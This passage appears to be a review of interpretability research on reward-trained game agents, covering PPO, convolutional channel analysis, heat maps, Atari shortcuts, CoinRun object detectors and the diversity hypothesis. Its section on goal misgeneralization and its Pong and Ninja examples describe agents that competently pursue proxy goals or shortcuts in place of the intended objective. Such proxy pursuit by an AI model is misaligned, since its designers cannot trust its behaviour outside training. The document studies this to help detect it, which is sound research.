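# Interpretability of small reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch

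## How reward-only agents are trained and how researchers look inside them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Modern agents are usually neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the reward, without copying human players or training first on text or photographs that people made.

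Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by examining its internals as well as its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Most of this work concerns language models, which first learn by predicting human writing. Agents trained only by reward are a useful contrast because nobody showed them how a person would do the task. If such an agent has an internal detector for coins, it cannot have learned it by imitation. Researchers have examined the internals of agents that play the platform game CoinRun, agents that run through mazes towards a piece of cheese, and recurrent networks that appear to plan their moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

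### Learning from reward in a four-square corridor

A simple example is a corridor of four squares, with a mouse on the first and a piece of cheese on the fourth. At each step the network receives an observation, here a picture of the corridor, and moves the mouse left or right. If the mouse moves into the left-hand wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on key concepts, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may leave things out. The picture of the corridor shows the complete state, but a single frame of a fast platform game does not, because it doesn't show which way anything is moving.

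The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards in an episode. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a mouse that walks straight to the cheese collects its reward on the third move, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A mouse that first bumps into the wall gets 0.9³ = 0.729. Without discounting, both would get a return of 1, so the mouse would have no incentive to reach the cheese sooner.

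Most of these agents have two outputs. The policy is the probability of each action given the observation. The value function estimates the future return from the current state, assuming the agent keeps acting as it does now. Suppose the untrained mouse moves left or right with equal probability. The value of the third square is about 0.736, because the mouse may reach the cheese on its next step or wander off and come back later. Moving right from there is worth exactly 1, and moving left is worth about 0.472. An action's advantage is its worth minus the value of the state, so moving right has an advantage of about +0.264 and moving left about −0.264.

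A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. In real games the advantages can't be calculated exactly, so the algorithm estimates them from episodes the agent has just played, using the network's own value output as a baseline. The most common policy-gradient method in the interpretability work is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps in several copies of the game, estimates the advantages, makes small weight changes over several passes through that batch of play, and then collects a new batch with the updated policy.

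Several passes over the same batch can wreck a policy, because the changes pile up while the data still describe the old behaviour. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one, as a ratio r, and maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. For the mouse on the third square, the old probability of moving right was 0.5. The objective rises as training pushes that probability up to 0.6 (a ratio of 1.2) and is flat beyond it. In the same way it stops rewarding cuts to the probability of moving left below 0.4. The minimum is there so that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty, on a scale where a random policy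 scores 0 and the best result 1.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the clipping removes the incentive for a large policy change but does not forbid one. The code that accompanies OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* page stops the passes early if the policy has changed too much.

Two features of this training matter for interpreting the network. When the policy and value function share their early layers, as in the CoinRun agent, a single training objective combines the policy term with the error of the value estimate, and often a bonus for randomness that keeps the agent exploring. A detector may therefore exist because it helps predict reward, even if it has little influence on the agent's moves. The agent also produces its own training data, so the data change whenever the policy does. *200 COP in MI*, a post on open problems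 in interpretability, gives this as a reason to expect trouble, because whether an action is good depends on what the agent does afterwards. Its author guesses that training leaves behind "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early on but now do nothing. The author disclaims expertise in reinforcement learning, but the guess is worth checking.

### Channels as maps of the screen

Agents that play from pixels usually process the image first with a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across it. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights, adds up the products, and sets any negative total to zero. It writes each result at the matching position in a new grid, called a channel. If a kernel's weights happen to match yellow wedges of cheese, its channel will hold high numbers where the cheese is and zeros elsewhere.

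Each layer has many kernels and so produces a stack of channels. Each kernel in the next layer takes the whole stack as input, which lets later channels respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling steps between layers merge neighbouring cells, which makes the maps coarser but preserves their layout, so a cell at the top right of a channel still corresponds to the top right of the screen. A researcher can colour the activations, stretch the map to the size of the frame and overlay it on the frame. If the bright patch follows the cheese from level to level, the channel tracks the cheese, or at least something that moves with it.

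*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a network of this kind for CoinRun. The network takes in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has five convolutional layers with 144 channels in total, few enough for one person to look at every map. The units in the dense layers that follow don't correspond to positions on the screen, because each one takes input from every cell of every channel. The last layer has ten outputs, nine for the possible actions and one for the value.

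The overlay can mislead. Each cell in a deep layer depends on a wide patch of the picture, so a bright spot gives only a rough position. A channel can also respond to different features in different places. For example, the CoinRun network had a coin detector that also responded to a speed indicator in the corner of the frame.

### The tools, and what each can prove

The simplest tool is the dataset example. The researcher runs the agent for a few thousand frames, picks out the ones where a channel was most active, and looks at what they have in common. If they all show cheese where the channel is active, "cheese" is a reasonable first label. But if the cheese is always beside the end wall, the channel may be detecting the wall instead.

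Attribution divides up one output of the network among the activations that fed into it. Hilton and colleagues used a version with the name of integrated gradients. If a is the set of activations in a layer and F is the rest of the network from that layer to the value output, the attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha \,\odot\, a$$

which means: scale the activations up from zero to their actual level, average the sensitivity of the output to each one along the way, and multiply by the activation. The shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at zero activation. If the value is 0.9 in some frame and the baseline is 0.5, the cheese channel might account for 0.3 of the 0.4 between them.

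A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer of the network to detect a chosen concept, such as whether the cheese is to the left of the mouse. High accuracy on frames it wasn't trained on shows that the information is present in that layer.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the features mixed together in polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that these units arise because networks store more features than they have units, so features must share them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that converts activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the original activations from them. It might split a channel that responds to both cheese and end walls into one feature for each.

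All four tools are observational, so by themselves they establish only correlation. A probe may read the cheese's position perfectly from a layer of the mouse's network even if the policy never uses that information. Attribution comes closer to showing cause than the others because it follows the network's own computation, but it also doesn't change the network or test a prediction. Barez and colleagues report that attribution methods can disagree widely about the same output, and that some give nearly the same results when the model's weights change. They also warn that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may be non-causal or illusory.

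To show that part of a network causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the network's internals and observe what the agent does. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. For example, researchers can ablate the cheese channel and check whether the mouse still finds the cheese. Hilton and colleagues did the equivalent by editing the CoinRun agent's weights so that it could no longer detect one type of obstacle. Zeroing can create a combination of activations that never arises in play, so the agent may fail only because its later layers receive unfamiliar input.

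Resampling, also known as activation patching, avoids some of that by putting in activations from another real input. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), researchers took the activations of cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in one place and inserted them while the agent ran another maze. The method works best on two nearly identical inputs that lead to different actions, because everything they share drops out of the comparison.

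Steering changes an agent's behaviour without retraining, by adding to or overwriting its activations or by scaling its weights. In the corridor example, the researcher would write a false peak at the left end of the cheese channel and see whether the mouse turns round.

Even these experiments prove less than people sometimes claim. If changing a channel makes the mouse turn round, the channel has some influence on its moves, but it may not be the whole mechanism or even the main one. If the mouse doesn't change course, the channel may still matter, because other parts of the network may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

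### Alien, entangled and readable

The question of whether the insides of these agents are strange could mean any of three things, and the answer for a single network can be different for each.

A feature or method is alien if it matches no concept that people already use for the task. A channel that follows the cheese matches a familiar concept, so it is evidence against alienness. Evidence in favour is much harder to get, because intervening on the feature must change the agent's behaviour, and people who know the game well must study the feature and fail to match it to anything familiar. A failed probe shows little, since the researcher may have tested for the wrong concept. A feature that nobody can name may also be a residue of memorised pixels rather than an alien concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description.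 This definition allows for alien concepts, but they say researchers have hardly explored them.

A representation is entangled if one unit encodes several things or if many units jointly encode one thing. A channel shows signs of the first kind if the dataset examples that activate it fall into unrelated groups and ablating it damages two unrelated skills. The second kind is likely if removing the best cheese detector barely hurts the agent's search for cheese, but removing a dozen weaker detectors as well does hurt it. Evidence against entanglement would be a single channel for one object, whose ablation impairs only the agent's handling of that object.

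A component is readable if its human label lets someone predict and change the agent's behaviour on new levels. For example, a researcher has good evidence for a label if they predict that a false peak at the left end will send the mouse left, and it does. If the intervention does nothing, or has an effect the label wouldn't lead someone to expect, the component is not readable, even if the label sounds natural and fits every picture.

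A familiar human concept such as "cheese" might be spread across forty channels. A feature that matched nothing in the chess books could still become readable once someone had worked out what it does and named it.

### What people still decide

Training without human examples removes only one human influence. People still build the game out of separate objects, draw those objects to be easy to tell apart, and choose what earns the reward. If an agent rewarded only for touching coins develops a coin detector, that is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency towards human concepts than it may appear.

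Researchers also choose the architecture, sometimes to make the agent easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues drew the agent's speed in the corner of each frame so that the network would not need memory. They also cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5, and found that this concentrated the object detectors in a single layer instead of spreading them across several, where they were mixed with features that were harder to interpret. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which examines an agent for the key-collecting game Heist, uses the same five-layer design. So when such an agent is easy to interpret, this is partly due to the researchers' design choices, and a larger network trained with the same reward might be harder to interpret.

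### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the training reward to teach. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent just performs badly.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including in CoinRun and maze agents. Their formal test requires that the agent's reward in the new situation is low and that its path is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of unoptimised ones. One natural way to compute the first mixture is to train an agent for every candidate goal, but they acknowledge that this is intractable in practice. They checked the definition explicitly only in a small grid world.

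The failure requires training varied enough to produce real skill, and a stand-in goal that coincides with the reward in training but diverges from it later. In the corridor, "go right" is such a goal. As long as the cheese is always on the fourth square, "go right" produces the same moves and the same return as "go to the cheese", so watching the mouse on those levels can't show which goal it learned. Moving the cheese will distinguish the two, and resampling or ablating the channels that track the cheese can too, in principle.

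## Atari agents: heat maps, clusters and hidden shortcuts

The first deep reinforcement learning agents that researchers inspected closely played games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. More than 50 of these games run in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment, which became a standard test bed after Mnih and colleagues published strong results on it in *Nature* in 2015. Their network, DQN (deep Q-network), estimates the return that will follow each action if the agent plays as well as it can afterwards. It has no policy output, so the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. DQN takes the last four greyscale frames as input, which lets it detect motion, and passes them through three convolutional layers and a dense layer of 512 units.

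Atari games start from the same screens every time. Breakout always begins with the same brick wall, and the opponent in Pong always follows the same program. An agent can therefore score well by learning facts about one screen, and its play will look as if it had learned the game.

### Plots of activations

Mnih and colleagues mapped DQN's activations with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) extended this approach to study strategy. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, mapped them with t-SNE, and coloured the points by facts extracted from the game, such as the player's position.

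In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good player digs a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces above the wall. The map had separate clusters for play before and after the tunnel. Once the agent entered the clusters for digging a tunnel, it stayed in them until it had finished one on the left. Another cluster held frames where an emulator bug had let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network assigned these frames values as high as those with a finished tunnel, which suggests that it grouped states by what was likely to happen next as well as by how they looked.

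In Seaquest, a submarine game, DQN scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. The clusters divided by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a rescued diver, so the network did represent divers. But its value estimates did not rise when the submarine carried one, and the agent sometimes shot at divers. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, while the bonus for divers comes only after the player has collected six, and DQN's training shrinks that bonus by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1.

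### One network, seven training methods

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released agents for 55 games, trained by seven algorithms on nearly the same network. Two of the algorithms were evolutionary, meaning they alter the weights at random and favour changes that raise the score.

Every network has its own activations, so t-SNE maps of two agents can't be compared directly. Instead, Such and colleagues mapped the console's memory, whose 1,024 bits hold the true state of the game. In Seaquest, the evolutionary agents and those trained by A2C, a policy-gradient method, visited similar states, diving to the bottom and shooting until their oxygen ran out. Agents trained by Ape-X, a descendant of DQN, learned to surface for air.

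The Ape-X agent had a channel in its third convolutional layer that tracked the submarine, and the image patches that activated it most contained submarines. An agent trained by Rainbow, another descendant of DQN, had a first-layer channel that responded to blinking. The oxygen meter blinks when air runs low, and so does the submarine, so it would have been easy to mislabel this channel as an oxygen meter detector. In the evolutionary agents, the researchers found no specialised submarine channel, and activity seemed more spread out. This impression came only from watching videos, but it suggests that how entangled a network becomes depends partly on the training algorithm, even when agents learn only from reward. The researchers removed none of these channels, so the channels' role in play is unknown. Images synthesised to excite single units gave mixed results.

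### How a perturbation heat map works

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a frame that matter most to the network's output. The oldest kind uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel, and tends to look like scattered noise. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues instead blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the output changed.

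Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft round mask that is strongest at the pixel (i, j) and fades to zero around it. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The frame stays sharp except near (i, j). If the ball is there, its pixels smear and the network has less information about its position. The researcher runs the network on both frames and compares the logits, the raw scores for each action before the network turns them into probabilities:

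$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Suppose the logits for "stay", "up" and "down" are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5 on the sharp frame, and 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 with the ball blurred. The logits change by 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, the squares of these changes add up to 1.2, and the heat at that spot is half of that, 0.6. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 spots on their 80-by-80 frames, and enlarged the resulting map to fit the screen. The same procedure with the value output gives a second map. A heat of 0.6 shows that something near the ball matters to the choice of action, but not whether that is the ball's position or its motion, or which action it favours.

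Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the heat lay almost entirely on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, several half-trained agents had heat on the corridors and none on the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

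The researchers also tested whether heat maps could reveal a hidden shortcut. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added a row of pixels to each frame that encoded the expert's next move. Control networks got random pixels instead. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their play, but the heat maps of the networks given the expert's moves highlighted the added pixels. Of 31 students who watched both agents play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as more robust from plain video and 58.1% did with heat maps. This was an easy test, though, because the added pixels were in a part of the screen with no other useful information and the researchers knew where to look.

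### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had tested their interpretations of heat maps. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim by Zahavy and colleagues that the Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

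Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the state of the game. They used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets a researcher place every object, so each altered frame is one the game could draw, unlike a blurred frame. If heat on the bricks means that the agent recognises a tunnel, the heat should move with the tunnel when the bricks move. They trained agents on two games and made heat maps in three ways, by gradient, by blurring and by masking whole objects.

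The heat map's highlighting of the tunnel in Breakout failed the test. Shifting the bricks sideways weakened the highlighting in one direction and strengthened it in the other. The highlighting also did not persist under a mirror reflection.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the heat map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The agent may have memorised a route and used the score to keep its place. The researchers held the displayed score fixed, counted it down from 3,000, or replaced it every few steps with zero or a random number. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, typically because it died early. The heat on the score hardly changed. Changes in heat and in reward were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 to 0.27 for the object maps. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these correlations is statistically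 significant, but their table has very small p-values for three. The heat map therefore could not show how the agent would react to a different score. The drop in reward does show that these agents depended on digits that have no effect on the maze. Zahavy and colleagues had suspected something similar in Breakout, where the best agents stalled near the end of the first wall of bricks and the second wall differs from the first only in the displayed score.

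The third hypothesis came from watching the maps, where enemies near the player seemed hotter. Over 1,000 frames, heat and distance had no consistent relation across the five enemies, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

The test was small, covering only three hypotheses in two games. The Breakout experiment also measured heat rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels. The findings better fit a narrower explanation, that agents trained on one fixed wall may learn a routine for one part of it, which people then describe with the general word "tunnel". Zahavy's agent dug its tunnel on the left, and the value heat in Greydanus's Breakout agent gathered at the far left of the wall.

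### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known shortcut in an Atari agent appeared in one that receives a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Fixed formulas turn the list into relations such as distance and speed, a small network learns to choose actions from these, and the network is then converted into a decision tree that a person can read. On nine games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary convolutional ones.

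The tree for Pong based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the game programs the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues then took convolutional agents they had trained on normal Pong and tested them with an opponent that was invisible but still playing. Their scores fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents' scores dropped in the same way. Before the change, heat maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong. When the researchers removed the opponent from their own agent's object list and retrained it, it could play both versions.

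The evidence is stronger for the decision-tree agent than for the convolutional ones, because the tree shows the rule directly. The convolutional agents may have failed partly because they had never seen a screen without a second paddle. Delfosse and colleagues avoid this problem in another version, where the opponent stays visible but stops after returning the ball. They cite both versions as grounds for doubting heat maps. They call the agents' failure goal misalignment, but the invisible-opponent result fits the definition of a capability failure better than that of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that falls to random play isn't competently pursuing any goal.

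They also describe the shortcut as previously unknown, which slightly overstates its novelty. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already compared an opponent that always tracks the ball with one that moves at random while the ball is moving away from it. Agents had much more difficulty learning to play against the second opponent, and the paper suggested that they were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

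### Clusters in games that change

Because Atari screens are fixed, frames that mean the same thing also look alike, which makes it hard to tell from a cluster plot whether an agent groups them by meaning or by appearance. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, therefore used Procgen, a set of games with procedurally generated levels. They also showed that t-SNE maps change drastically with the random seed or the number of frames.

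Their replacement is a small network that learns, alongside the agent, to map its activations to points on a plane, keeping similar states close together. Eight reference points on the plane define the clusters, and each state belongs to the cluster of its nearest reference point. The map is stable after training. In the platform game Ninja, the clusters corresponded to skills such as jumping to a higher ledge. Frames within a cluster also differed more in their pixels than they did with an untrained network (an average distance of 142, compared with 88), so similar looks can't explain the grouping. Fifteen paid evaluators watched clips from three games and gave average ratings of 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5 for how consistent and helpful the clusters were, but they had no arbitrary clusters for comparison.

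Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents form such clusters by themselves. Their method makes this hard to establish, because the added training also pulls the agent's activations into tighter groups. Their t-SNE plot of an ordinary agent for CoinRun, another Procgen game, shows no clear clusters.

The clusters helped to find shortcuts. In Ninja, the agent must touch a mushroom at the right-hand end of the level. The cluster for approaching the mushroom depended on the end wall, not the mushroom. In one episode, when the wall was in view but the mushroom wasn't, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge for a long time. In Jumper, a radar points towards a carrot. When the researchers erased the carrot from a frame, the frame stayed in the "touching the carrot" cluster. They edited only one frame and did not check the agent's next move.

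### What a shortcut shows

An agent's strategy can be strange even when it refers only to familiar objects. "Line up with the other paddle" is a short rule about objects that every Pong player knows, and it is readable because it lets us predict that the agent will fail when the opponent disappears. But few people would think of playing this way. A person watches the ball because they know it decides the point, whereas an agent trained only on reward has no reason to prefer the ball to anything that moves with it.

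A rule that is easy to state can still be hard to find. Heat maps of Pong agents highlighted the agent's own paddle in one study and all three moving objects in another, but neither study's maps singled out the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues found the rule because they had named every input in advance. But their decision tree could refer only to the objects and relations they had named, so it could not have revealed a cue that people have no name for.

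## CoinRun: object detectors and the effect of varied levels

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, avoiding enemies, lava and buzzsaws. The program generates each level at random, so an agent can't do well by memorising one screen, as it can in many Atari games. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues looked for the features an agent learns in CoinRun. They found detectors for many of the game's objects, tested two of them by editing the network, and proposed that such features are readable because the training levels vary.

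The agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion time steps. It has no memory and chooses each move from a single frame. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value output estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step the agent will take to get there. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 51 steps, the value is 0.999⁵¹, or about 0.95. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

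### From channels to objects

The object detectors are in layer 2b, the third of the five convolutional layers. To see which of its 32 channels matter, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide the value output among them, approximating the integral with ten steps from zero to the actual activations. This gives a number for every channel at every position on the map, which is positive if the activation there raises the estimated chance of reaching the coin and negative if it lowers it.

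That makes thousands of numbers per frame, too many to read. The researchers condensed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which finds a few recurring combinations. They put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a table X, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel, and split it approximately into two smaller tables:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each row of H is a weighted combination of the 32 channels, and W gives the strength of each combination at each position. No entry may be negative, so combinations can add to each other but never cancel out. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first put the positive and negative parts into separate rows.

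With four recipes, they got one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent itself. They labeled each recipe by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. Nearly all the weight in a typical recipe was on a single channel, so the objects were already fairly separate in the network and the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered. In one frame they show, ten position-recipe pairs accounted for more than 80% of the attribution.

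A longer list of 16 recipes, computed from raw activations instead of attributions, is less tidy, with some entanglement of both kinds. Four recipes respond to two things, with labels such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Some things also appear in several recipes, with two labels mentioning buzzsaws and three mentioning the left end of a platform. The coin recipe also responds to the speed indicator in the top left corner, but this probably does little harm. The agent is always in the centre of the frame and the coin is always ahead of it, so a coin never appears in the left half, and later layers can separate the two signals by position.

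The attributions sometimes had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw channel had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens because some features always occur together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could learn to add 1 for each, or to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, since training favours neither option.

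### Mistakes the detectors explain

If the labels are right, they should help explain the agent's errors. Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when the estimated advantage of an action was unusually high or low, which happens when something unexpected occurs or the value estimate is wrong. They found two frames in which the network detected an object that wasn't there, and they call these hallucinations.

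In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. Attribution traced the jump to the coin detector, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The buzzsaw detector had responded to the agent, which was drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. There was also a real buzzsaw in the frame, but most of the drop came from the agent's figure. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's play.

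The interface also helped explain why the agent failed some levels. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it couldn't take the hidden buzzsaw into account, and it drifted too far right before the buzzsaw came back into view. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Hilton and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how often such explanations work.

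### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Editing the weights is a much stronger test because the prediction could have turned out to be wrong. If a recipe really is the buzzsaw detector, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other skills.

Let v be the buzzsaw recipe, written as a column of 32 weights. The researchers built the projection matrix

$$P = I - \frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,vv^{\mathsf T}$$

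where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying a set of activations by P removes the part that lies along v and keeps the rest. In a layer with three channels and a recipe v = (0, 1, 0), activations of (4, 7, 2) become (4, 0, 2). The researchers multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P at every position of its kernel, so that the layer no longer had any access to the buzzsaw signal. Because v was almost entirely one channel, this was close to deleting that channel's connections to the next layer.

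They then ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies did not rise. A second edit removed the detector for enemies moving left. Losses to those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, and losses to buzzsaws stayed the same. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, which is less surprising given that enemies can turn round.

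This is good evidence that the labels are readable. But the agent did not become blind. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible and ran the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. Total blindness therefore adds 31.83 percentage points to the failure rate, and the edit added 12.39:

$$\frac{12.76-0.37}{32.20-0.37} \approx 0.39$$

On this measure, the edit removed about 39% of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. The measure is rough, since failures need not rise in proportion to how badly the network detects the object. Still, most of the ability survived the loss of the channel that best fits the label. By repeating the procedure, the researchers removed about 50% of the ability before the agent's other skills suffered.

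The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. The recipe for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is a likely candidate, though the researchers don't establish which other channels are involved. The one channel labeled as a buzzsaw detector accounts for less than half of the detection, so someone who read only the labels would overestimate its role.

### Why only one layer was readable

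Hilton and colleagues found features in the other four layers much harder to label. The early layers seemed to hold memorised arrangements of coloured pixels, and the late layers seemed to hold hard-to-decipher mixtures of several objects.

They explain this by what varies between levels. CoinRun's generator shuffles the positions of objects, so a network that has to cope with new levels needs to locate objects wherever they are. But the generator draws those objects from a small set of images, so the network can recognise a buzzsaw by a few telltale pixels and doesn't need to learn anything more general about its shape. The rules of the game never change, so the late layers can also rely on combinations that suit those rules.

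This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction (such as pixel patterns, objects or rules) if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. The reason for the "only if" is that a network can overfit when the data lack variety, and overfitted features make no general sense to a person. They admit that the "if" is looser, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

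The layers also differ in how much of the frame each cell depends on. Given the kernel sizes, a cell in layer 2b depends on a patch 24 pixels wide, enough to hold an object and some of its surroundings. A cell in the fifth layer can depend on the whole 64-pixel frame, so some mixing of objects is expected there in any network of this shape, however varied its training. Cutting the network from 12 convolutional layers to five also helped to concentrate the detectors. So the variety of the levels may explain why the network has object detectors without fully explaining why they are so concentrated in one layer.

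### Clouds of colour

Feature visualization is a standard way to find out what a unit in an image classifier detects. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the resulting image often contains recognisable textures or parts of objects. On the CoinRun network, the method produced only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer.

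Hilton and colleagues tried to get better images by varying how much they jittered the image between adjustments, penalising extreme colours, and using different targets for the optimisation. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures for the objects, and with noise added to the frames. None of these changes noticeably helped.

They suspect that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. A few pixels are enough to tell a coin from a buzzsaw as long as every frame comes from the game. But the optimisation can search all possible images, most of which look nothing like the game, and a detector that relies on a few pixels can respond to almost any of them. Real frames that activate a channel avoid this problem, so the researchers could label channels with dataset examples but not with synthetic images.

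Hilton and colleagues see the failure as partial support for the diversity hypothesis, since the features are hard to interpret where variety is lacking. But adding visual variety did not fix the problem. They suggest that the relevant measure may be variety relative to what the task requires, because training puts no pressure on the agent to replace a crude cue that still tells the objects apart after the pictures change. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody has an independent measure of how much variety a task requires.

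In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, an undated set of slides, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues describe a further difficulty that is specific to agents. An agent with a memory coordinates its actions over many frames, so a single image may not be the right thing to synthesise. The agent can also use the game itself as a kind of memory, because its actions change what it sees later. The optimisation would then need gradients through the game, which ordinary game code doesn't provide. They therefore train a second network to generate realistic sequences of play, and adjust that network's input instead of the pixels. This let them generate sequences that raise or lower the value output, produce a chosen series of actions, or activate one unit of the agent's memory. Because the generator learned from the game, its sequences look like the game, but the method is also unlikely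 to reveal that a detector responds to something that never occurs in play.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

Hilton and colleagues tested the diversity hypothesis directly by limiting the number of training levels. They trained two agents at each of seven sizes between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two researchers then rated every agent's features without being told the number of levels. They counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently responded to the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. A background object, for instance, should have no effect on the value.

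For each size, the table shows the average of the two agents' success rates and the average of the four ratings. The last column shows the lowest and highest rating.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
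| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

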